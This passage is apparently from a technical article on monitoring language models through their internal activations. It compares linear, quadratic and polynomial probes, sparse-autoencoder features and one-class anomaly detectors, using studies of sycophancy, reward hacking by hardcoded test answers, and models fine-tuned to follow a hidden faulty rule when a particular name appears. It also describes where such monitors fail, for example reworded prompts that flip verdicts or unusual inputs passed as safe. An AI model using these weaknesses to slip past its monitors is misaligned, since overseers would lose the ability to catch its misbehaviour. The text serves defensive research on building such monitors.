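The constant c contains every term that does not depend on x, including half the logarithm of |Σ_safe|/|Σ_harm|. The method is now quadratic discriminant analysis, and its boundary can be an ellipsoid or another curved surface.

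The smallest useful example has a single coordinate with a mean of 0 in both classes, a variance of 1 in the safe class and a variance of 9 in the harmful class. The score is

½(x² − x²/9) + ½ log(1/9) = (4/9)x² − log 3

which is positive when x is more than about 1.57 from zero in either direction. That rule catches 60% of the harmful cases and flags 12% of the safe ones, and the score's AUROC is 0.80. A linear probe has nothing to work with, because the difference in means is zero and so is its weight. Any other weight would still give an AUROC of 0.5, since both classes are symmetric about zero.

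The linear probe fails less badly here than its AUROC suggests. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the quadratic score catches 39% of the harmful cases. A linear probe that flagged values above 2.33 would have the same false-positive rate and catch 22%, because the harmful class has longer tails.

When an unfamiliar input lies far from both class means, the quadratic term outgrows the rest of the score and strongly favours the class with the wider spread. In the example, a value of 10 scores +43, which amounts to certainty that the input is harmful. If the two variances were swapped, the same value would score −43. Harmless requests cover almost every subject, so the safe class could well be the wider one along many directions, and a quadratic monitor would then pass bizarre inputs as safe with high confidence. A linear score also grows with distance, but it doesn't favour a class for having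 the wider spread.

Estimating separate covariances also takes more data. The harmful-class covariance has to be estimated from harmful examples alone, which are usually scarcer. Even if the true covariances are identical, noise makes their estimates differ, which adds a spurious quadratic term to the score.

Learning the quadratic weights by ordinary training also takes a lot of compute. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) compares probes that detect whether a word is singular or plural. With 512 coordinates, a linear probe took 38 seconds to train, while a full quadratic probe took 44 minutes and was no more accurate. With 768 coordinates, the quadratic probe exceeded the experiment's compute limit, and Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096. A Gaussian monitor avoids this training because it computes its quadratic weights by inverting two matrices, but it still requires good estimates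 of those matrices.

### Do real classes differ in spread?

Separate covariances are worth the extra work only if safe and harmful activations vary differently across examples. Covariance across the tokens of a single response is a different statistic. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, measured this difference between classes for three pairs of classes. They ran 100 sentences per class through gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and BERT-large, an older text encoder. They averaged the final-layer activations over each sentence and kept the top 50 principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most.

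For each pair, they divided the size of the difference between the two covariance matrices by the matrices' average size. A ratio of zero means the matrices are identical, and the ratio cannot exceed about 1.41 when the two are equal in size. They shuffled the class labels 1,000 times and recomputed the ratio each time to see how large it would be by chance alone.

| Pair of classes | gpt-oss-20b | BERT-large |
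|---|---|---|
| Computer science and Shakespeare | 1.238 (p < 0.001) | 1.267 (p < 0.001) |
| Information security and theory of computation | 1.268 (p < 0.001) | 1.195 (p < 0.001) |
| Hate speech and other tweets | 0.416 (p = 0.025) | 0.492 (p = 0.130) |

The academic pairs have covariances that are almost as different as they could be. This shows that classes can differ greatly in spread, but part of the difference may only reflect sentence length. An average over a short sentence varies more than an average over a long one, so a class with shorter sentences could look wider for that reason alone.

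The result is weak for hate speech, the pair closest to what a safety monitor has to detect. The difference is about a third of the size and is statistically significant at the 5% level in only one model. When Ponde and colleagues preceded each tweet with an instruction to classify it, the difference shrank slightly in both models and was no longer significant in either. All the tweets came from one collection about the 2020 US election, and its debatable labels may have made the difference less clear. For example, "Worship of dictator trump." is labelled as hate speech.

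Ponde and colleagues conclude that neither the means nor the covariances distinguish hate speech from other tweets. As evidence about the means, they report that tweets from different classes were only about 1% farther apart than tweets from the same class. This doesn't rule out a good linear probe, because the directions with the most variance dominate such distances, and the classes may differ in other directions.

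The direction that best separates two classes can account for very little of the variance in a model's activations. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) built conversations in which a user contradicts the assistant's answer and the model either gives in or holds its position. They used linear discriminant analysis to find the direction in the final layer that best separates the two outcomes. The outcomes separated cleanly along that direction in both models tested, although it accounted for 0.1% of the total variance in Gemma 3 12B and 84.7% in Llama-3.1-8B.

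Those plots probably overstate the separation. In Gemma the class means were 9.36 standard deviations apart along the chosen direction, but logistic-regression probes on held-out examples had AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.98 for the two kinds of sycophancy. If the classes are normally distributed, those AUROCs correspond to a gap of only two to three standard deviations. The held-out results still show that sycophancy is easy to detect in Gemma, so a direction can be useful without having much variance.

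The share of variance does affect which simplifications are safe. On a model like Gemma, unrelated variation would obscure a direction with 0.1% of the variance under plain Euclidean distance, but not under Mahalanobis distance. Keeping only the main principal components, as TrajGuard does, could discard the direction, so anyone copying that step would need to check that the reduced activations still separate the classes.

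A harmful class with an unremarkable spread usually doesn't need a curved boundary, even if it is made up of dissimilar kinds of case. In thousands of dimensions there is usually room for one direction that picks up several kinds, as long as the training examples include them all. Baez and colleagues provide a small test of this, since they studied giving in on facts and giving in on opinions separately. On Llama, a probe fitted to the factual cases had an AUROC of only 0.61 on the opinion cases, and a probe fitted to the opinion cases scored 0.70 on the factual ones. A single linear probe fitted to a mixture of both scored 0.92 on each, matching or slightly beating each specialised probe on its own kind.

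### Learning the curve directly

The best evidence on whether a curved boundary improves detection comes from a method that does not use class statistics, the truncated polynomial classifier in *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2026). It starts with a logistic-regression probe and adds a term built from products of pairs of coordinates, then one built from products of three, and so on up to five. Training adds one term at a time and freezes the earlier ones, so an operator can stop after any term and still have a working classifier.

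A separate weight for every pair of coordinates would mean about 14 million weights on Gemma 3 27B, and the later terms would need vastly more. So the term of degree k has the form

λ₁(u₁ᵀx)ᵏ + λ₂(u₂ᵀx)ᵏ + … + λ₆₄(u₆₄ᵀx)ᵏ

where each u is a learned direction and each λ a learned weight. The whole classifier has about 1.4 million parameters on that model, and the linear probe has 5,377. The term with k = 2 can reproduce whatever separate Gaussian covariances would add, provided that the two inverse covariances differ along no more than 64 directions.

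Oldfield and colleagues trained on about 69,000 prompts from WildGuardMix, using activations averaged over all tokens, and compared their classifier with a linear probe, a bilinear probe (a sum of squared projections) and a small neural network. These are the F1 scores on the test prompts:

| Probe | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 30B | gpt-oss-20b | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 88.03 | 85.53 | 86.70 | 83.24 |
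| Bilinear | 88.79 | 84.87 | 87.13 | 84.78 |
| Small neural network | 88.49 | 85.48 | 87.86 | 83.77 |
| Polynomial, five terms | 88.86 | 85.57 | 88.05 | 84.48 |

The polynomial beat the linear probe on every model, by 0.04 to 1.35 points. The choice of layer can matter more. On Gemma, moving the linear probe from layer 40 to layer 32 raised its score from 86.86 to 88.03, a bigger improvement than the polynomial added at layer 32. The Llama figures in the table come from layer 16, but in a wider search both kinds of probe did better on the validation prompts at layer 12. There the linear probe scored 84.62 on the test prompts and the polynomial 84.78, so most of the polynomial's gain on Llama disappears when the layer is chosen well.

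The gains were larger than average in a few categories. At layer 40 of Gemma, the full polynomial was almost ten percentage points more accurate than the linear probe on prompts about individuals' private information and on prompts about stereotypes and discrimination. The Multi-Layer Prototype Moderator also missed stereotypes and discrimination more often than any other category, and its linear boundary may be part of the reason. But the 1,725 test prompts are spread over many categories, so a ten-point difference in one category could come from a handful of prompts.

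The polynomial helped more on prompts from a different source. On ToxicChat, which supplied no training examples, it lowered the false-positive rate from 12.5% to 8.0% and raised the true-positive rate from 78.7% to 82.2%. Since both rates improved, a different threshold cannot explain the whole difference. The improvement was smaller on an OpenAI moderation dataset, with the false-positive rate falling from 32.6% to 32.0% and the true-positive rate rising from 85.4% to 90.0%. These two comparisons are the strongest evidence for a curved boundary, but they come from one layer of one model.

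The extra terms need not add much computation. Oldfield and colleagues also tested a version that evaluates the next term only when the probability of harm is still close to one half. It often matched the full polynomial while using only slightly more parameters per prompt than the linear probe.

These results don't directly test quadratic discriminant analysis, which computes its curve from two estimated covariances instead of learning it from the labels. But even with 69,000 examples and many curves to choose from, the learned version improved the average F1 by little more than a point at best, so separate covariances are unlikely to do much better on harmful prompts. With less data they could easily do worse. Oldfield and colleagues did not test small training sets, but they expect their own classifier to need stronger regularisation on them.

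### A handful of harmful examples

One might expect class statistics to have an advantage when the training set is small. For example, an operator may have thousands of records of normal behaviour and only three confirmed cases of deception. The operator can estimate a shared covariance almost entirely from the normal records, and needs the three cases only to estimate the deceptive class's mean. Three examples are too few to estimate a separate covariance for that class, because they can vary in at most two directions.

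In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) studied probes trained with few positive examples but did not test a Gaussian method. They compared linear probes, probes on learned features, attention probes (which learn how much weight to give each token) and a probe that compares an activation's cosine similarity to the two class means. The last uses class means but no covariance. They suggest trying linear discriminant analysis in future work.

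Their main result is that plentiful negative examples help when positive ones are scarce. They detected spam with Gemma 2 9B and dishonest answers with Llama 3.3 70B, using between 1 and 10 positive examples. For the five best probes, training with all the available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty) instead of equal numbers of positives and negatives raised the average AUROC by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. The benefit nearly vanished with 50 to 150 positives. When probes trained on emails were tested on text messages, using all the negatives raised AUROC by only 0.012 and lowered the true-positive rate at 1% FPR by about three percentage points.

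Tyagi and Heimersheim also used a language model to write extra spam emails based on the real ones. Doubling the number of positives with these synthetic emails helped about as much as doubling the number of real examples, but increasing it ten or twenty times made the results worse on average. The cosine-similarity probe got much worse with the larger amounts, perhaps because near-identical synthetic emails shift the class mean towards themselves. A Gaussian monitor uses the same mean, so it may well have the same weakness.

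We therefore don't know whether adding a covariance would help with so few positives. A well-estimated covariance reduces the noise from ordinary variation. But a mean of three examples also contains whatever those three happen to share, which the Mahalanobis distance can magnify. Anyone with the stored activations could easily test this by adding the method to the comparison.

### What only class statistics provide

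Linear probes in general share several advantages that people claim for class-conditional monitors. They reuse activations that the model has already computed, need a few kilobytes per layer, add almost no computation at runtime and can raise an alarm before the model replies. Their scores can be converted into probabilities of harm in the same way. Logistic regression can also match the accuracy of a shared-covariance monitor, given a good layer and a well-chosen penalty.

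Class statistics make refitting easier. The means and covariance can be computed from running totals, so an operator who confirms a new harmful case can add it to the totals and recompute the weights without keeping the old activations. Refitting needs no training loop, only a choice of shrinkage. This is convenient for a monitor that changes every week, but it doesn't make any single version more accurate.

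A monitor with separate class covariances can detect a class that differs only in spread, as in the example with variances 1 and 9, which no linear probe can do reliably. For harmful requests, though, nobody has yet shown that such differences are large enough to matter. A builder should start with a shared covariance and switch only if separate covariances perform better on held-out data from more than one source.

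The pair of distances is the more useful extra. In the two-dimensional example, the points (2, 0) and (42, −5) both score −1.5, so a linear probe classifies both as safe. The first point's squared distances to the safe and harmful means are 1 and 4. The second point's are 541 and 544, so it resembles neither class and the "safe" verdict is unreliable. A monitor that checks both distances before subtracting can send such an input to a reviewer. It must store the inverse covariance, which takes about 67 megabytes per layer for Llama-3.1-8B in 32-bit numbers, compared with 16 kilobytes for a linear probe's weights.

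## Raw activations or learned features

The monitors described so far compute their statistics from the coordinates of raw activations. A builder can instead convert each activation into learned features, which often respond to recognisable concepts, and compute the statistics from those. Operators can then see which concepts triggered an alarm. In published comparisons, though, monitors using features have not consistently detected harm better than those using raw activations, and the conversion can lose part of the signal.

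### From an activation to a list of features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train separately on a model's activations, usually from a single layer. Its encoder turns an activation x into a longer list of feature values z, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

z = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D z + b_D

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each column of W_D is one feature's direction, so the rebuilt activation x̂ is a weighted sum of directions plus a constant. Training looks for the matrices and offsets that minimise

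‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ z_j

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises large feature values, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. Some SAEs drop the second term and instead keep only the k largest feature values for each token. Neither version needs labelled examples.

A feature fires when its value is above zero. One SAE that Chen and colleagues used for anomaly detection turns 4,096 coordinates into 16,384 features, of which about 100 fire on a typical input. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used an SAE for Llama-3.1-8B with 131,072 features, of which 47 fire on an average token. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, only the list of features is sparse, since the activation itself still has thousands of non-zero coordinates.

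### Counting how often a feature fires

A normal distribution fits such a feature poorly. Suppose a feature has the value 5 on 2% of safe inputs and 0 on the rest. Its mean is 0.1 and its standard deviation is 0.7. A normal distribution with these parameters puts 44% of its probability below zero, though the feature is never negative. The value 5 is seven standard deviations above the mean, so the distribution gives a value that high a probability of about one in a trillion, but it occurs on one in fifty safe inputs. The covariance matrix is also hard to estimate, because with 131,072 features it has 8.6 billion distinct entries, and most pairs of rare features will never fire together in a few thousand examples.

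A better summary stores two things for each feature and class: the firing rate π, and the distribution g of the feature's value when it fires. The feature's contribution to the log-likelihood ratio is then

ln(π_harm / π_safe) + ln(g_harm(v) / g_safe(v)) if it fires with value v

ln((1 − π_harm) / (1 − π_safe)) if it does not fire

For example, a feature might fire on 2% of safe inputs and 40% of harmful ones. If we ignore how strongly it fires, firing adds ln(0.40/0.02), or about 3.0, to the score, and not firing adds ln(0.60/0.98), or about −0.49. If one request in a hundred is harmful, the probability of harm rises from 1% to 17% when the feature fires and falls to 0.6% when it doesn't.

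The strength of the firing can increase or reduce this. Suppose firing strengths follow an exponential distribution, with an average of 1 in safe inputs and 3 in harmful ones. A firing of strength 1 then subtracts 0.43, for a total of about 2.6, while a firing of strength 4 adds 1.57, for a total of about 4.6.

Adding up the contributions of many features assumes that they fire independently within each class. Suppose the SAE contains two copies of the feature above, which always fire together. The second copy adds no information, but the monitor adds 3.0 twice and gets 6.0. If one request in a hundred is harmful, it then estimates an 80% probability of harm when the correct figure is 17%.

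Features in real SAEs seem to overlap. When Fomin removed 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features from a monitor, its AUROC fell by only 0.1 percentage points, apparently because other features carried the same information. A builder can keep one feature from each group that fires together, or fit logistic regression to the feature values, which can divide the weight between duplicates. The main comparisons below use logistic regression, so they test the features but not the use of class-conditional statistics to score them.

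Rare features also need care. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) reports that firing rates differ by many orders of magnitude. In its measurements on a close relative of the SAE, no ordinary feature fired on more than 10% of the data. If a feature fires on three of 1,000 harmful examples and none of 1,000 safe ones, the ratio of its rates is infinite, and a single firing would decide the verdict. Adding two imaginary examples to each class, one where the feature fires and one where it doesn't, lowers the ratio to 4 and the feature's contribution, the natural log of that ratio, to 1.4.

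The builder also has to decide whether to count feature firings by token or by whole input. If a feature has a 0.1% chance of firing on each token, independently of the others, it will fire at least once in 18% of 200-token prompts. Longer prompts therefore set off more features. If the harmful training examples are longer than the safe ones, as elaborate jailbreaks tend to be, a monitor that counts by whole input could partly be measuring length.

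### Do features detect harm better?

Tillman and Mossing (2025) report the most favourable evidence for features in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, using activations from a version of GPT-4o. Their SAE had about 512,000 features, with 64 firing per token. They max-pooled each feature over each passage, taking its highest value on any token. They then kept the 1,000 features whose average differed most between the classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared this with a raw-activation probe, a logistic regression fitted to the last token's activation.

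The tests compared raw activations with learned features on harassment and violence in 2,610 passages labelled by experts, wrong answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. The learned features generally did better, except on sentiment, where they did worse when training data was scarce. With plenty of training data, a monitor using ten features was competitive with larger ones at detecting harassment.

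Much of the features' advantage came from max-pooling. Without it, they did substantially worse at detecting harassment and violence. Max-pooling did not help the raw activations. A feature's highest value shows whether its concept appeared anywhere in the passage, while the highest value of a raw coordinate has no such simple meaning. However, Llorente-Saguer detected harm well in small models with max-pooled raw activations. A 2024 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research journal, had found that max-pooled features did about as well as raw activations, or slightly better, on synthetic data.

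The features helped less on unfamiliar data. Tillman and Mossing trained monitors for harassment and violence on English and tested them on other languages. They also tested transfer between single messages and longer conversations. In two of these four cases, the feature-based monitor transferred worse than a raw-activation probe that did equally well on familiar data.

Fomin's results on malicious prompts are mixed. The benchmark has 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, including harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract secret information. Fomin trained each monitor on all the datasets but one and tested it on the one left out. On Llama-3.1-8B, raw activations had an AUROC of 0.912 and SAE features 0.838. The raw probe read the final layer and the SAE an earlier one, but this does not explain the gap. The table gives the share of prompts classified correctly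 when both read the same layer:

| Model | Raw activations | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.3% | 74.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 68.3% | 76.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.0% | 81.2% |

On the smaller Llama, two datasets of instructions hidden in emails and other documents account for about 7.3 points of the 7.8-point gap between the monitors. Across the other fifteen datasets, features did about as well as raw activations. The result on Gemma is also less favourable to features than it looks. The raw probe ranked the prompts well on Gemma, with an AUROC of 0.920, slightly higher than on the smaller Llama. Its low accuracy probably comes from the fixed threshold of 0.5, which an operator would have adjusted.

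Fomin also tested a Gaussian monitor on raw activations from the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B. It classified 76.0% of prompts correctly, 5.8 percentage points below logistic regression on the same activations and slightly above the SAE features.

Broader comparisons favour raw activations. Kantamneni et al. (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that features sometimes did better on individual datasets, but that adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. Also in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs helped detect harmful intent in prompts unlike the training data. Linear probes did better, which was part of the reason the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

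Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, objects that most such tests use clean labels and data close to the training set, and so may underrate SAEs. The objection is somewhat reasonable for tests on clean datasets, but Fomin and the DeepMind team both tested on unfamiliar data and still found no reliable advantage for features. A builder who only wants to detect harm should start with raw activations and try max-pooled features as an alternative.

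Features also take more computation. The encoder for 131,072 features has about 537 million weights, while a linear probe on the same activation has 4,096. A monitor that needs only 1,000 features can skip the rest, which leaves about four million weights. Skipping features does not work with an SAE that keeps the k largest values, because finding the largest requires computing them all. Tillman and Mossing solved this by replacing that rule, after training, with a fixed threshold that all features share.

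### Naming the concepts behind an alarm

The best reason to accept the extra cost is that a reviewer can see what set off the alarm. Fomin gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to play an AI from a universe without restrictions and explain how to make "energetic materials". The monitor gave it a score of 0.896. Fomin multiplied each feature's value by its weight and labelled the features by summarising the text that activates each one most. The largest contributions were:

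| Feature | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Toxic roleplay | +15.9 |
| Harmful AI responses | +13.4 |
| Non-English text or encoding | +10.8 |
| Dual-mode jailbreaks | +4.1 |
| Chemicals and explosives | +3.2 |

Several of these names fit the prompt well and would help a reviewer far more than a score alone. But the third name is wrong or at least misleading, because the prompt is in plain English. A feature for inappropriate content involving minors also appears further down the list, though the prompt does not mention any such content.

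The list is also one-sided, because it shows only positive contributions. These ten add up to 59.7, but a score of 0.896 corresponds to a total of only 2.2, so the remaining features and the constant must add up to about −57.5. A reviewer who saw only the top ten would think the evidence overwhelming, although the rest of the sum nearly cancels it. A fair explanation would also list the largest negative contributions.

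Some features also get their weight from a quirk of one training dataset. Fomin found that 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama-3.1-8B, and 44% on Gemma, lost more than half their weight when one dataset was left out. Reducing these features' influence on the explanation changed its top twenty features for 98% of the prompts tested.

A feature's name does not establish what the model is doing, either. An earlier article in the Transformer Circuits Thread describes features for deception, power-seeking and dangerous content in Claude 3 Sonnet. It warns that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different. A deception feature could fire because the user is asking about a novel with a dishonest narrator.

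The features that fire can also change even when the request stays the same. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) fitted feature-based monitors for harmful prompts on Gemma 3 4B and Llama-3.1-8B, then altered the test prompts without changing their meaning, for example by adding an irrelevant sentence or a formatting wrapper. The AUROC stayed above 0.90 for every kind of change, but between 4.2% and 9.5% of the verdicts changed. Resetting about twenty features to their original values reversed 72% of the wrong verdicts. Firing rates measured on plain prompts may therefore be wrong for prompts inside an application's template, so a builder should collect training examples in the format the monitor will meet.

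### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE rebuilds an activation only approximately. The activation is the sum of the reconstruction and an error, x = x̂ + e, so a linear probe's score splits in the same way:

wᵀx = wᵀx̂ + wᵀe

A monitor that reads only features has no access to the second part, the reconstruction error. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) found that the error contained most of the signal for one probe. The probe detects reward hacking in Qwen3-8B, here code that passes the visible tests by hardcoding their answers. Its margin on the raw activations was 3.84, of which the reconstruction kept 1.00 (26%) and the error contained the rest. Removing the 50 features that best accounted for the probe's score changed 32.7% of its classifications on the reconstructions but only 2.1% on the raw activations.

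The same team had more success with a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B, where the reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the original activations. This figure is not directly comparable to the 26%, because it covers the whole activation rather than only the part that one probe uses. An SAE could reproduce most of an activation and still lose the one direction a monitor needs. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the work of Kantamneni and colleagues, likewise warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to an SAE's usefulness for other tasks.

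A new probe fitted directly to the features might find evidence that the original probe did not use, so the 26% does not limit how well features could detect reward hacking. But a builder who already has a good raw-activation probe should compute both parts of its score on held-out examples, which takes minutes, before replacing the probe with features or using features to explain its alarms.

### Very large activations

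Reconstruction scores can also mislead because many language models produce huge values in a few coordinates at certain tokens, often the first. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that these values put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. An SAE that reproduces this direction gets an excellent score even if it reconstructs the rest poorly. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction.

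The large values also made the features that seemed most important unreliable. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much removing each one harmed the model's predictions, then retrained the SAE from a different random start. In the worst-affected models, about 47 of the top 50 features had no counterpart in the second run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Many different sets of features can combine to form the same dominant direction, and each run found a different set.

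To remedy this, they remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, the share of top-50 features that reappeared in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The error outside the dominant direction fell by up to 34%. Some published SAEs largely avoid the problem because their developers rescaled the activations or discarded the extreme ones.

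The dominant direction seems to matter little for detection. Delisle and Tan fitted classifiers for sentiment, news topic and emotion, using either raw activations or SAE features averaged over tokens. On Llama-3.1-8B, raw activations gave an average accuracy of 86.4% with or without the dominant direction. That direction alone gave 38.4%, compared with about 35% for guessing. With 20 features, accuracy was 79.4% for an ordinary SAE and 79.3% for the corrected one. With 100 features, it was about 83% for both. The correction is therefore more useful for explaining alarms than for making them more accurate.

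A dominant direction can also weaken a Gaussian monitor on raw activations, because shrinkage pulls every variance towards the average. In Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan found that one direction held 99.7% of the variance even without the first token, which makes the average variance more than 300 times the typical variance in the other 3,583 directions. With a shrinkage weight of only 0.1, the added variance would make up about 97% of the total in a typical direction, and the monitor would lose most of the benefit the covariance could provide.

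In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, leaving out the first token reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, so a monitor that reads only the last token should be largely unaffected. A builder can check for the problem by measuring the leading direction's share of the variance at the chosen layer and token. If one direction dominates, the builder can remove it before estimating the covariance and compare monitors built with and without it on held-out examples.

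## Anomaly detection with examples of normal behaviour only

A one-class detector, unlike a two-class monitor, needs no labelled examples of the harm. It uses a single mean and covariance fitted to the activations of trusted, normal examples, and flags any new activation whose Mahalanobis distance from that mean exceeds a threshold. A flagged input is therefore unusual, but not necessarily harmful.

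In the two-dimensional example, the safe mean was (0, 0), the harmful mean was (2, 1) and the variances were 4 and 0.25. The harmful mean and the point opposite it, (−2, −1), both have a squared distance of 2²/4 + 1²/0.25 = 5 from the safe mean, so a one-class detector gives them the same score. The two-class monitor also uses the harmful mean, so its log-likelihood ratio is +2.5 for the first point and −7.5 for the second.

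### The cost of not knowing the direction

Distance is a weak signal when activations have thousands of coordinates, because the chance variation in all of them adds up. For Gaussian data with p coordinates, the squared distance of a normal input averages p and has a standard deviation of √(2p). With 4,096 coordinates, the average is 4,096 and the standard deviation is about 90.

Suppose a type of harm shifts the activation by 5 standard deviations in one direction and changes nothing else. The squared distance rises by 5² = 25 on average, which is little more than a quarter of the squared distance's own standard deviation. A two-class score that measures the activation along that direction rises by the full 5 standard deviations. With both thresholds set for a 1% FPR, the two-class score catches 99.6% of the harmful cases and the one-class detector catches about 2%. To catch half of them,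 the one-class detector would need a shift of about 14.5 standard deviations.

Even a few labelled examples help. Suppose the builder knows the safe mean and covariance exactly, and every harmful case has the same shift of size δ. Averaging m harmful examples gives an estimate of the direction, and the expected AUROC is roughly

Φ(δ² / √(2(δ² + p/m)))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For δ = 5 and p = 4,096:

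| Labelled harmful examples | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None (distance only) | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.99 |

Real harmful cases vary more than this, so the gains in practice would probably be smaller.

Reducing the number of coordinates also helps. If the builder keeps 50 directions and the harmful shift lies within them, the one-class detector catches about 45% of the harmful cases at a 1% FPR. Without harmful examples, though, the builder can't check that the shift lies within those 50 directions.

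The squared distance works much better for a harm that changes the activation slightly in every direction. If harmful activations have the same mean as normal ones but 5% more variance along each of the 4,096 directions, the squared distance rises by about 205 on average, and its AUROC is 0.94. A linear probe would be at chance because the means are the same. This may partly explain why one-class detectors can do well in practice. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, the best one performed nearly as well as a labelled probe.

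Image classifiers provide some evidence for this explanation. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that unfamiliar images varied more than familiar ones even along directions in which familiar images barely varied. They also replaced the separate class means with a single mean and covariance for all the training images. On a classifier trained to recognise animals and vehicles, both versions detected photographs of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.939, so using the class labels did not improve detection in this test.

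### Models that follow a hidden rule

For language models, the most thorough tests use models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave in some contexts. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) introduced this method in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned models to answer yes-or-no questions correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice, and by a faulty rule when it contained the name Bob. For example, when a prompt with Bob's name asked whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, the model would answer yes if the city's longitude was positive. They built 96 such models from eight base models and twelve sets of questions.

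They then fitted a one-class detector to Alice's easy questions and tested whether it could tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. The average AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the kind of probe. At every layer, a probe estimated whether the proposed answer was true, and the detector used only these estimates instead of the raw activations, so for a model with 32 layers it worked with 32 numbers. In 32 dimensions the squared distance has a standard deviation of 8, so a 5-standard-deviation shift in one dimension, which adds about 25, would stand out clearly. Most of the probes needed questions labelled true or false, but none needed examples of Bob's behaviour.

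All the trusted prompts in this test contained the name Alice, so a detector could succeed just by noticing that the name was missing. To fix this, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones. The trusted data used four of the Alice-like names and the easiest quarter of the questions. The test data used twelve other names of each kind and the hardest quarter. On Mistral 7B, the change made detection by Mahalanobis distance worse, or at least no better, on every task except modular addition, so some of the earlier success probably came from the names.

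Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B separately on each task and tried many detectors. These are the mean AUROCs of some of those fitted to trusted data alone:

| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, raw activations | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor, raw activations | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Mahalanobis distance, SAE features | not reported | 0.729 |
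| Count of new SAE features | not reported | 0.737 |

The local outlier factor is high for a point in a sparser region than its nearest neighbours. The Mahalanobis distance on SAE features ignored correlations between features. The last detector counts the features that fire on an input but never fired on the trusted data. SAE features did no better than raw activations here, though the SAEs were trained on the base model and may have lacked features that the fine-tuning created.

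### Arithmetic and everything else

The results split sharply by task, which the averages don't show. For each task, the next table gives the mean AUROC across the detectors fitted only to trusted data, and the best result.

| Task | Mistral, mean | Llama, mean | Mistral, best | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
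| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Hemispheres | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

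On Llama, the Mahalanobis detector's 0.741 is the average of near-perfect scores on the five arithmetic tasks (0.993) and chance-level scores on the other five (0.489). An operator who relied on that average would misjudge the detector's performance on all ten tasks. The "best" columns also overstate achievable performance, because choosing the best detector for a task requires labelled anomalies, which are unavailable in this setting.

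Some of the failures occurred because Llama had not learned to treat the two groups of names differently on science questions or hemispheres, which left little for a detector to find. It had learned to do so on city populations and sentiment, but the Mahalanobis detector still scored only 0.491 and 0.541. Another problem with the science questions was that the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones, so the test data differed greatly from the trusted data for reasons unrelated to the faulty rule.

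Detection also depended on how far apart the two groups' activations were, which Johnston and colleagues measured as the squared distance between the group means divided by the total variance. No detector did well where this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly where it was above 0.1. Probes trained on labelled examples can work at lower ratios. The sycophancy direction that Baez and colleagues found in Gemma 3 12B accounted for so little of the variance that, with classes of equal size, the ratio would be below 0.01, yet probes on that model detected sycophancy well. A one-class detector may therefore fail where labels would help most.

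An alarm did not mean that the answer was wrong, either. The faulty rules often give the right answer by luck, and Mahalanobis distance separated the groups slightly better on questions where they did (0.828 on Mistral and 0.750 on Llama) than on questions where they didn't (0.790 and 0.712). Mechanistic anomaly detection, the research programme behind these experiments, aims to detect when a model reaches its answer in an unusual way. These alarms are correct by that standard, but an operator who wants to catch wrong answers would count many of them as false.

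### What more detectors would add

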